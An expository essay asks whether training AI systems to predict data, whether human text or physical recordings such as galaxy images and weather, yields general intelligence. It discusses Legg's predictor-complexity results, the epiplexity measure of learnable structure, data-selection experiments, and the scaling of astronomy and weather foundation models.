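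To predict one fixed sequence, we only need a predictor built for that sequence. It counts how many items it has seen, runs the program that generates the sequence, and outputs the next item. Its length is the complexity of the sequence plus a small constant. Often a much simpler predictor is enough. A thousand random bits followed by zeros forever is a fairly complex sequence, but a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no errors after the first thousand items.

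Predicting many sequences is harder, because every predictor has a sequence that defeats it. That sequence can be made by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor always predicts 0, the result is a string of 1s. If it repeats the last item it saw, the result alternates. The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor and an instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough.

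These results count against the argument that predicting a complex domain forces general intelligence. The general predictor has to be complex because it must handle every sequence up to some level of complexity, including those designed to defeat simpler predictors. A system trained on planetary orbits only has to predict orbits. More complicated orbits may require a bigger dedicated predictor, but even predicting them perfectly never requires a predictor that also handles chess or tax law.

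A predictor dedicated to human text need not be narrow, because it has to do whatever its source requires, and people produce that text by reasoning about nearly everything. Someone could accept Legg's theorem and still hold that predicting the physics professor requires knowing physics. The generality would then come from the people in the data, and predicting a source without people in it would not require such generality.

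Legg's paper also contains a result that supports the other side. Some individual sequences need complex predictors, but those sequences are practically impossible to compute. One short predictor is enough for all sequences that a program can generate at a reasonable speed. It tries every program up to a certain length and follows the first one that fits. A general method can therefore be a shorter program than a dedicated one, which is roughly the Economy premise. But after 100 items, Legg's predictor runs about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each, or some 6 × 10^60 steps to predict one bit. His theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, and by those measures the general predictor is complex.

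### A measure that rewards breadth

Where Yudkowsky and Soares give no formal definition of general intelligence, Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, had already proposed one, based on success across many environments. Their measure of the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a program can describe and that never gives more than 1 unit of reward in total. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The weights come from Solomonoff induction, so simpler environments get more weight.

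IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the highest level, but it gets a very low score. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2^−1000 to the sum, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, usually picks the best one so far, and occasionally tries something at random. That agent would play chess very badly, but it picks up simple regularities in many environments, and an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 2^980 times the weight of chess.

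The measure is for agents that act, but we can treat each prediction as an action and reward accuracy. A perfect predictor of the night sky then gets the maximum score in one environment. Under this weighting, that environment counts for less if the sky is more complex.

The score is uncomputable because K is, and the weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) points out that the score depends on which universal computer is used to measure program length, and calls that choice "highly nontrivial". In a sufficiently odd programming language, chess could be one of the shortest programs, and Deep Blue would score well. But any weighting spread over many dissimilar environments will still give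 a low score to a system that succeeds in only one.

### Matching the data and nothing more

Sceptics can reach a similar conclusion from log loss alone. The expected loss is lowest when the predictor's probabilities equal the true ones, so a perfect predictor matches the distribution of its data, and training doesn't reward anything beyond that.

Sceptics about pretraining as a route to superintelligence apply this to text. Suppose a network trained on web pages had discovered how to align AI systems with human intentions, and someone gave it the opening words "The solution to alignment is". The best prediction would still be a continuation saying that nobody knows, because that is how people on the web continue such sentences. Presenting the text as a textbook from 2050 wouldn't help much, since web pages that open that way are mostly about how to prompt language models. More training makes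 the network better at predicting what the web contains. At first this also makes its output more accurate, but at some point its predictions improve only by imitating human errors more closely.

On this view, it is pointless to ask whether prediction leads to superintelligence without specifying the data. Training on a huge record of superintelligent systems at work might teach a network a great deal, but no such record exists. Training on a star catalogue could reward nothing beyond matching the catalogue perfectly.

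This is right about the predictor's outputs but weaker on what has to happen inside the network. To get the probabilities right, a system may need abilities that never show in its answers, and the sceptics allow that the thinking behind web text might add up to human-level intelligence. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. In Sutskever's example, a model predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel has to solve a mystery that the novelist never had to solve.

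Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built a small version of this situation. They generated sequences of 512 items from eight symbols, using a new random table for each sequence that gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it. A transformer saw part of the table and then had to predict the sequence. The best available method was to read the visible probabilities from the table and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The transformer's final loss matched what this method would achieve, so it had learned to estimate probabilities, which the program that generated the data never does.

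This shows that in-context learning can emerge from training on data whose source has no intelligence, which is more than you would expect from a simple reading of "matching the data". But it was important that each sequence used a new table, because if they had all used the same one, the network could have stored the probabilities in its weights without needing to estimate them.

### Why a limited learner may need more than the law

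The best reply to all of these results is that they don't account for how much computation prediction takes. The shortest program for the physical world may consist of a few equations and a starting state, but no learner could run it to predict a thunderstorm, let alone a city. A real predictor has to find shortcuts, and these may take far more bits to write down than the equations do.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Whether a cell is alive at the next step depends only on its own state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive now, so the rule fits into a few lines. With enough computation, one can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. A predictor with too little computation for this has to learn that certain patterns recur. Some sit still, some blink, and some,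 known as gliders, travel across the grid. It also has to learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. None of this is written in the rule, and a larger grid has more patterns worth learning. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that this holds for every limited predictor of the Game of Life, but they have measured the effect in networks trained on a similar system.

Much of human science looks like this. Chemists predict reactions without solving the equations for every electron, and biologists predict an animal's behaviour without modelling its atoms. If a stream involved enough of these levels, a limited predictor might need something like chemistry, biology and psychology to predict it well, even though one set of physical laws produced all of it. The 1,000 bits that describe the source would then be a very poor guide to how much a network could learn from the stream.

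How much of this happens depends on the recording. If it shows every cell of the Game of Life at every step, the next frame follows from the rule alone, and a next-step predictor has no use for gliders. Shortcuts become valuable when the frames are far apart or part of the state is hidden. Nightly positions of the planets leave little out, and the calculation from one night to the next is cheap. A weather record leaves out almost all of the air between the stations, and anyone predicting from it has to think in terms of fronts and storms. (In chaotic systems like the weather, small gaps in the measurements also limit how far ahead any method can see.)

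The reply shows that a network may have much more to learn from a simple law than the law's length suggests. But these richer shortcuts would amount to general intelligence only if they were also useful outside the domain that made them necessary. A thorough knowledge of gliders doesn't help with medicine, and neither does AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go. Finzi and colleagues also say that a network can extract a great deal of structure from its data without any of it being relevant to a particular new task.

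## Measuring how much structure a data stream can teach

The length of a physical law is a poor measure of how much a recording can teach a learner with limited computation. The number of bits in the recording is also a poor measure, because most of them may be noise. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity to avoid both problems. Epiplexity is the amount of structure, in bits, that such a learner can extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to that learner.

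### The definition

Suppose someone wants to send a dataset in as few bits as possible. She can send a program that assigns probabilities to the data, followed by the data themselves in a code based on those probabilities. The coded data take up as many bits as the program's total log loss. A more detailed program may predict better and so shorten the code, but it is longer itself. The best compromise is the program P that minimises

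|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the whole dataset and the second term is the expected log loss. Statisticians have long used this kind of sum to choose between models of one dataset. Finzi and colleagues use it to compare datasets, and they add a time limit T, so that only programs that finish within T steps can compete. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy.

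In effect, each extra bit of program has to reduce the loss by more than one bit. For a million fair coin tosses, a program of perhaps a few dozen bits that always assigns a probability of one half has a loss of a million bits. No program can lower that loss, so a longer one would only add length. The epiplexity is therefore those few dozen bits, and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1 a million times, a short program predicts everything, so both numbers are close to zero.

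The time limit matters for data that only look random. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed, say 256 bits, into a much longer string that looks like coin tosses. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed until one fitted and then predict the rest of the string, but for anyone with a realistic amount of time, the string is effectively random. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also prove that datasets with high epiplexity exist, but the proof only guarantees that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so the case for rich structure in natural data rests on measurements.

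The definition implies a low ceiling on the epiplexity of planetary positions. The winning program can't be longer than a program for the true source that runs within the time limit, because no program has a lower expected loss than the true source, so a longer one would have a higher total. The starting state of the Sun and planets takes 3,150 bits. If Newton's laws, the orbit calculation and the size of the measurement errors take another 10,000 bits, say, the epiplexity of a few centuries of nightly positions is at most about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. The time limit hardly matters here because the calculation takes little compute. A real network that never finds the short program may store far more, but the extra bits would reflect the network's limitations more than the richness of the data.

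### Estimating it from a training run

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train transformers of different sizes and estimate how many bits it would take to describe each trained network. They do this by describing the training run. Listing the weights can give far too high a number, since a large network trained on little data has many weights but has learned little.

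Imagine a sender and a receiver who have identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first training item in a code based on the network's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. They repeat this for every item, so the receiver ends up with all the data and the same trained network as the sender. The total cost is the sum of the losses along the way. To get the cost of the network alone, one subtracts what the same data would cost with the finished network:

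epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on item i just before training on it − loss on item i with the finished network)

On a plot of training loss, this is the area under the curve and above its final value. The method is called prequential coding.

The table below applies it to four streams with invented numbers. Each stream has four million items, and the middle columns give the average loss in bits per item over each successive million. The time-bounded entropy of a fresh dataset of the same size is the final loss multiplied by four million.

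| Invented stream | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 million |
| Ticking clock | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Stream A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 million | 8 million |
| Stream B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 million | 8 million |

Streams A and B end at the same loss, but the loss on B takes longer to fall, and the estimate for B is 1.2 million bits higher than for A.

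One weakness is that a badly tuned network could produce B's curve on A's data by learning more slowly. Finzi and colleagues therefore tune the learning rate, vary the network's size and shape and the amount of training, and look for the settings that minimize the sum of program length and loss for each computing budget. This corrects much of the bad tuning, but any slowness that comes from the transformer design itself still counts as structure.

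The subtraction is also not rigorous. It relies on an identity about Kolmogorov complexity, but training runs give only upper bounds on the quantities in that identity, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound on anything. The subtraction also doesn't guarantee that anyone could reconstruct the network within the time limit.

A stricter method, requential coding, uses a teacher network and a student network. The teacher usually trains on the real data. At each step, the student trains on an artificial item that the teacher has generated, and the sender only has to tell the receiver which item this was. Because the receiver has a copy of the student, the cost is roughly the gap between the two networks' predictions:

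KL(teacher‖student) = Σ p(teacher) × log₂ [p(teacher) / p(student)]

If the teacher gives two outcomes probabilities of 90% and 10% and the student gives each 50%, the step adds about 0.53 bits (plus a small overhead) to the description of the student. If they agree, the step adds almost nothing, however random the item is. The sum over all steps is the length of a description from which one could rebuild the student.

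Finzi and colleagues estimate that the stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler one. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports about twice the memory and 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training when the teacher and student have the same design. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly, especially datasets of the same kind, so a ranking is more trustworthy than the exact number of bits. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025), whose date must be a slip because it explains the 2026 paper, describes even the stricter method as a "plausibly better set of heuristics". It is wrong, though, that the main experiments use only the simpler method, since those on cellular automata and chess, and the smaller of the two comparisons with text, use the stricter one, with a teacher and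 student.

Measuring the epiplexity of a new stream requires choosing a computing budget, a dataset size, a network design and a way of splitting the data into tokens. Epiplexity usually grows with the budget and dataset size, so a fair comparison between two streams must use the same budget and dataset size for both.

### A tiny rule with a lot to learn

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of which is on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are only 256 rules. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is on, and otherwise it stays as it is.

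Finzi and colleagues trained networks on three of these rules. Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, and the loss quickly fell as far as it could. Rule 30 produces such disorder that the loss did not fall. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as computation increased, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two. Each rule takes eight bits to specify, so the length of the rule does not explain the difference.

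The team then varied the computation budget for networks predicting 64 steps ahead under rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others wrote out every fourth row on the way, splitting the 64 steps into 16 stages. With small budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with computation. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

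The team thinks the direct networks didn't have enough computation to apply the rule 64 times, so they had to learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when these collide. More computation let them learn more kinds of pattern. The step-by-step networks with enough computation probably learned the rule itself, so they didn't need this knowledge. The team inferred this from the lengths of the descriptions rather than by looking inside the networks, but the explanation fits the sudden drop well.

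The first half of this result supports the view that physical data can teach a great deal. An eight-bit rule gave a limited learner far more than eight bits to learn, so a recording can contain a lot of structure even when the physics behind it is simple. For natural data, where simulating the underlying laws is infeasible, Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will normally reveal more structure. The blog post on *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives an example closer to general reasoning. A short program can in principle list every theorem whose proof a computer can check, by trying all possible strings. That would take far too long to be useful, so a limited predictor of theorems would do better to learn whatever structure many of them share.

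The second half of this result gives sceptics some support. Once a learner can run the law, it no longer needs the patterns, so a more capable learner can need to know less. This can happen early if running the law takes little compute, as it does for nightly planetary positions. Even before the collapse, everything the networks had learned was about rule 54.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that the epiplexity of simulated market crises can fall sharply when the learner already has the simulator's code. But this only holds if the learner can run the code. A network too small to apply rule 54 dozens of times would still need to learn the moving patterns even if it had the rule.

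### Chaos and hidden information

Natural systems are often chaotic, and recordings of them leave out part of their state. Finzi and colleagues tested both complications on artificial data.

The chaos experiment used the Lorenz equations, a standard example of a system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A network had to predict the state so far ahead that knowing the starting state no longer helped. The loss and the epiplexity were nearly the same whether or not the network received the starting state. Yet the network learned, to a reasonable approximation, the butterfly-shaped region the system stays in and how often it visits each part. Similarly, a network might learn about the climate from a long weather record, even though it couldn't learn to forecast the weather on a particular day next year. The overall distribution is real structure, but a network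 that has learned it has nothing more to gain from the chaotic details.

To test the effect of hidden information, the team removed up to five cells from a row of 32 and trained a network to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The network could lower its loss by working out the missing cells from the part of the answer it had already seen. The loss settled at one bit per missing cell, the lowest possible value. As more cells were removed, epiplexity rose, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially. A network can therefore learn more from an incomplete recording than from a complete one, if it has enough compute to infer what is missing. This is a reason to prefer sky surveys to tables of orbits, since a survey records light and leaves the network to infer distances and masses.

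### Text, chess, images and video

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, records of online chess games and small greyscale images. They turned each into a sequence of tokens, one for each character of text or chess notation and one for the brightness of each pixel. The networks had up to 160 million parameters, and the computing budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The paper's main text gives 5 billion tokens for each dataset, but a caption gives 1 billion. The appendix and the computing budget both support 5 billion. Training the largest network on 5 billion tokens and then running it on another 5 billion takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, whereas using 1 billion for each step would take only 1.3 × 10¹⁸.

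Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. The images had the most information but the least structure, because over 99% of their information was random to the networks, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Ranking the datasets by size in bits would therefore greatly overrate the images.

Chess ranked second, and its records had more structure for these networks to learn than pictures did, even though chess is a narrow domain and pictures show all sorts of things. A high score can come from depth in one subject as well as from breadth, and epiplexity doesn't distinguish between them.

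For larger datasets, the team used published scaling laws, including laws for video. If one writes the term for the amount of training data D as (D₀/D)^β, one can calculate the area under the curve without training anything. With unlimited computation and a dataset of M tokens, it comes to

epiplexity = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

in natural-logarithm units, which one divides by 0.693 to get bits. The next table uses their constants for a trillion tokens of each kind of data. The results are calculated from the formula for unlimited computation. The team's own comparison used a budget of 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train Meta's Llama 3 70B, and it gave the same broad ordering.

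| Data | β | D₀ (tokens) | Epiplexity (billions of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 billion | 90 |
| Images, 32 × 32 codes | 0.560 | 163 million | 14 |
| Images, 16 × 16 codes | 0.441 | 44.4 million | 14 |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 codes | 0.718 | 179 million | 7.5 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 million | 5.0 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.820 | 89.4 million | 3.1 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 2.66 million | 1.3 |

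In the rows marked "codes", another network first replaced the raw pixels with entries from a learned list. Finzi and colleagues think this raises the epiplexity because the predictor can mainly model what the image shows instead of fine detail. They say the figure for video is lower because successive frames are largely the same.

The estimate for text is more than six times higher than any other in the table, which is good evidence that transformers can learn more per token from text. The size of the gap is much less informative, partly because the estimate depends on how the data are divided into tokens. At 16 × 16, switching from pixels to codes more than quadruples the estimate for the same pictures. A token of text is a piece of a word, while a token of an image may be a single pixel, so a trillion tokens of each aren't comparable amounts of material. The constants for text also come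 from different experiments than those for images and video. And a low β, meaning that the loss falls slowly as data increase, raises the estimate whether there is a lot to learn or the transformer is just inefficient on that kind of data.

None of these datasets records planets, galaxies or weather. Ordinary pictures and video show people, buildings and tools, so measurements on them may overstate how much a model could learn from purely physical data. They may also understate it, because low-resolution images omit most of the detail that a scientific instrument would record.

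### The same games in a different order

Changing the order of the data can also change how much a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position of the pieces and one with the final position first. With unlimited computation, the order would make no difference to the total information. But working out the final position from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, while predicting the moves from the final position requires a network to infer how the game could have reached that position.

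The networks that saw the position first had higher loss and higher epiplexity. At small budgets the two kinds of network did not differ, probably because both were learning only surface patterns. After further training on new chess tasks, they did equally well at puzzles. But the position-first networks were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so despite their higher loss they had learned more that was useful, at least within chess.

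The order of a physical recording, such as the order of patches in AstroPT's galaxy images, may matter in the same way. Predicting early observations from later ones, or a planet's mass from its effect on its neighbours, could require more inference than predicting the next reading. So a low score for one format doesn't establish how much a model could learn from the underlying observations.

### Choosing training data by epiplexity

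Finzi and colleagues warn that training on data with higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee a more capable system, because the measure counts structure whether or not a new task needs it. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well epiplexity works as a guide for selecting and generating data.

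They first trained a separate network of 124 million parameters on each of five collections: web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, scientific preprints and computer code. Each network was trained on 15 billion tokens and then evaluated on seven standard language tests. Epiplexity correlated with average test score at 0.88, while the overall size of the network's weights correlated with it at just 0.01. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only five points and is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Web pages ranked highest on both epiplexity and test score, and preprints and code ranked lowest on both. The tests consist largely of questions in everyday English, so web pages may have helped because they resemble the tests.

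Su and colleagues then built a method called EpiSelect, which adjusts the mixture of data during training. It fits a scaling law to the loss on each of 30 text collections, predicts where more training would add the most epiplexity, and samples more from there. They compared it with training on the collections in proportion to their size and with ADO, an earlier selection method. These are the average accuracies on ten tests:

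| Network | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The smaller network did no better than with ADO, within the variation of a few tenths of a point between runs. The larger one gained half a point over ADO and 1.1 points over no selection. So epiplexity seems to be a reasonable guide to choosing among collections of text, though the benefit is modest. Using these results to choose between text and telescope images would be a much bigger extrapolation.

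They also trained one network to write artificial text that would raise another network's epiplexity. Both started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that had already learned from human text. The second network's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But it reached 76.0 when an unmodified GPT-2 wrote the text, so most of the gain came from training on artificial text of any kind. The epiplexity method made essentially no difference to the score when both networks started from random weights, with no earlier training on human text.

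## Finding where prediction of physical data stops improving

Sceptics expect prediction of physical data to stop improving once a network has learned the relevant physics. Several teams have trained networks on galaxies, stars and weather, and some of their results do level off. But a loss curve can flatten because the rest of the data is noise, because chaos makes the future unpredictable, or because the network is too small or badly designed. The last cause doesn't support the sceptics' view, since a better network would continue to improve.

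### Telling noise, chaos and a weak learner apart

A telescope's camera adds random error to every pixel, and no network can predict that error. If this noise stops the improvement, networks of different sizes and designs should all level off at about the same loss, even when they predict only the next item. Using a better camera would lower that loss even though improving the network would not. Astronomers can sometimes measure this entropy floor directly by photographing the same patch of sky twice. Unless something in the sky has changed, the differences between the two pictures are noise.

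An average loss can hide chaos, because the next step may be perfectly predictable. To see chaos, one has to plot the error against lead time, which is how far ahead the network predicts. In a chaotic system, the error starts small and grows until the forecast is no better than a guess based on long-run averages. If chaos is the limit, good networks of every size reach that point at about the same lead time.

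If the learner causes the plateau, a larger network, a different design or longer training lowers the loss further. With too little training data, the loss keeps falling on the training examples but not on new ones. But networks that share a design can all level off above the lowest achievable loss.

Loss can stop falling as networks grow because of a limit in their design, even when the data could be predicted better. Suppose networks of one design with 10 million, 100 million and a billion parameters reach losses of 2.30, 2.10 and 2.09 bits, and a network of another design reaches 1.90. The plateau near 2.09 is then a limit of the first design. If repeated photographs show that noise accounts for 1.60 bits, better prediction could still remove 0.30 bits from the second network's loss. Most published scaling studies only report losses for one design at several sizes.

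### How far ahead anyone can see

If an error in a chaotic system grows tenfold in every period of length τ, the starting error is δ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, then the forecast horizon is

T = τ × log₁₀(Δ/δ)

The horizon depends only on the logarithm of the measurement precision, so making the measurement ten times as precise adds just one more τ.

For the Solar System, a commonly quoted figure is that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years. If we know the Earth's position to within 15 metres today, the error is 150 metres after 10 million years and 1.5 kilometres after 20 million. After 100 million years it has grown by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so we can't predict where on its orbit the Earth will be. Measuring its position to within 1.5 metres would add 10 million years to the forecast. To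 double the horizon to 200 million years, we would need to know the position to within 1.5 nanometres, or the width of a few atoms.

Past the horizon, better reasoning cannot improve predictions without better measurements. A superintelligence with the same 15-metre error and the right laws would lose track of the Earth at the same time as a well-written orbit program. Reasoning can help a little before that, because a learner can combine many noisy readings into a better estimate of the present state. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred readings makes the estimate ten times as precise, which adds one τ to the horizon. Once the learner has extracted everything the record contains about the starting state, only new measurements help.

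The formula doesn't show how close anyone is to the limit. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead can take exponentially more measurements, but points out that humans need not be close to such limits.

Chaos also makes no practical difference to a network that predicts planetary positions from one night to the next, because an error takes 10 million years, or 3.65 billion nights, to grow tenfold. Measurement noise should make the loss level off, and this should happen early because a short program can describe the source of the data.

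For the weather, the formula overestimates how much forecasting time better measurements add. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, and errors in the smallest ones grow fastest. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined physics-based simulations in which the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the one before. For example, if the first tenfold improvement added three days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total gain would never exceed six days.

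### Galaxy images

AstroPT's documentation makes the modest claim that predicting the next piece of astronomical data requires a model to internalise some understanding of the underlying physical processes. In *AstroPT*, Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2024) trained eight versions of the model, from 1 million to 2.1 billion parameters, on 8.6 million galaxy images. Loss fell as model size increased to about 89 million parameters, then levelled off. *Exploring galaxy properties with a multi-modal foundation model* later used a version with 90 million parameters because larger ones brought no significant improvement.

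This is the clearest case of saturation in these studies, and it happened at a size that is very small for a language model. The amount of data may partly explain it. Each image has 1,024 patches, so the training set contains about 8.7 billion. Smith and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a text model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 8.7 billion tokens are enough for about 430 million parameters, so a text model with 2.1 billion would also have been too large for this dataset. The rule doesn't explain why the version with 309 million parameters had so little to gain, but it may not apply to images, because a patch holds far more numbers than a text token.

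Smith and colleagues expect that the cause is the information density of the images, and they planned to check this with richer data such as galaxy spectra. The way they prepared the images may also have mattered. To represent a galaxy, they averaged the network's activity over only the central 64 patches, where the galaxy sits, and many of the other 960 patches would have been mostly empty sky. They rescaled every patch to the same average and contrast, which turns the faint noise in an empty patch into a strong pattern that the network can't predict. Much of the loss may therefore have been noise that better preparation would have removed.

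A later release, astroPT v2.0, gives some support for this. Its models were retrained on images cropped and zoomed so that the galaxy fills most of the frame, and its model page reports "some promising scaling". This is a brief remark about a plot, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the original plateau was partly due to how the images were framed.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether a linear formula could estimate galaxy properties from the network's activity. The estimates were better for larger networks, and the scores for stellar mass and tightly wound spiral arms jumped at 12 million parameters. But they tested only the five sizes up to 89 million, so we don't know whether these scores level off along with the loss. The formula could also partly recover a galaxy's position in the sky, probably because the survey used different telescopes for different regions. A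 network can lower its loss by learning a telescope's quirks as well as by learning astrophysics.

In their 2026 follow-up, Duraphe and colleagues tested networks with 1, 21 and 100 million parameters, and again the larger networks' activity was more informative. Even the largest was too small to show what happens beyond the old plateau. The team also found that galaxy properties emerged in the same order whether the network predicted the next patch or filled in hidden ones, which makes it more reasonable to compare AstroPT with models trained to fill in hidden patches.

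### Ten times the size, with little to show for it

AION-1 is one of these. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (*AION-1*, 2025) trained it on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. The data came in 39 forms, including images, spectra and positions, and the network learned by predicting hidden parts of an observation from the visible ones. The team then froze the network and trained small add-ons for all tasks but the two searches. For those, they directly compared the network's representations of different galaxies.

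| Task | 300 million parameters | 800 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift, from images and brightness (R²) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Age of a galaxy's stars, from the same data (R²) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sorting galaxies into ten shapes (accuracy) | 84.0% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Outlining spiral arms (overlap) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Finding merging galaxies (ranking score) | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.384 |
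| Finding gravitational lenses (ranking score) | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

R² is the share of the variation between galaxies that the prediction explains, and 1 is the best possible value on all these scales.

The stellar ages are the most informative row. A separate network of a different design, trained from scratch to estimate galaxy properties from images, also scored 0.45. The same thing happened with the rate of star formation, where all three sizes of AION-1 and the separate network scored 0.64. When Parker and colleagues gave AION-1 the galaxies' spectra as well, the scores rose to 0.53 for age and 0.72 or 0.73 for star formation. Better measurement helped where a larger network and a different design did not, which is how a floor set by the data should look. (The "true" ages are themselves estimates from a physical model, so errors in them may also hold the scores down.)

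Merging galaxies are the exception. They make up about 2% of the images in that test, and the largest network was clearly better at finding them than the smallest. This is only one result, but it suggests that flat scores on common tasks don't prove a network has stopped learning, since the remaining improvement may be on rare objects.

AION-1 also handled some combinations of data it had not been trained on. A classifier trained to recognize galaxy shapes in one survey's images was 84% to 86% accurate on another survey's, despite different filters and pixel sizes. The network could also produce a plausible spectrum in one survey's format from an image in another's, though its training data never paired the two. This is transfer, but only between views of the same kinds of object. Even within astronomy, more variety didn't always help. When Parker and colleagues added stars from the Gaia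 space telescope to the training data, the loss on the main galaxy survey went up. At these sizes, competition between stars and galaxies for the network's capacity seems to have outweighed any benefit the stars brought to predicting galaxies.

### Weather models that beat the physics

Weather is a harder test than galaxy pictures because the networks have to predict change over time. They typically learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A network takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, these networks outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computing power.

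Few people expected this. One earlier estimate put the data needed for skilful forecasting of this kind at about 10³⁰ years. Anyone who declares that a stream of physical data has nothing more to teach should keep that estimate in mind. These comparisons don't show where more data or larger networks would stop helping, but they do show that physics-based forecasts had not reached the limit of what past weather could teach. (The networks didn't start from raw nature, however, since a physics-based model had already helped to produce their training data.)

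Hassanzadeh and colleagues then examined what kind of dynamics the networks had learned. They trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information, and running the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow very quickly. Yet their network gave useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The networks were also chaotic in a different way from the atmosphere. They lacked the butterfly effect, in which smaller errors grow faster, and their errors grew at the same steady rate whatever the starting size.

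The team traced all of this to coarse data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on equations with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and could also predict the past. Networks given the full data behaved much more like the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model, showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps was useful for 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add an error.

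These networks seem to have learned how small motions affect large ones on average, without learning to track the small motions themselves. This shortcut works very well for forecasting, and it supports the point that a limited learner may need patterns that physical laws don't state explicitly. But it also means that a network can forecast better than a physics-based model without having learned the physics, and that training on a more complete recording can produce a worse forecaster.

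### Storms stronger than any in the data

One way to test what a weather network has learned is to remove the strongest hurricanes from its training data and see whether it can still predict them. The same equations of motion govern weaker and stronger storms, so a network that had learned those equations should be able to predict the strongest ones. If it had instead learned what usually happens next, it would probably predict a weaker storm, like those in its training data.

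*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) lists Sun and colleagues (2025) among evaluations that exposed "substantial shortcomings" in forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe cyclones, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues include unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. These models may do well in conditions that were common in their training data and badly outside them.

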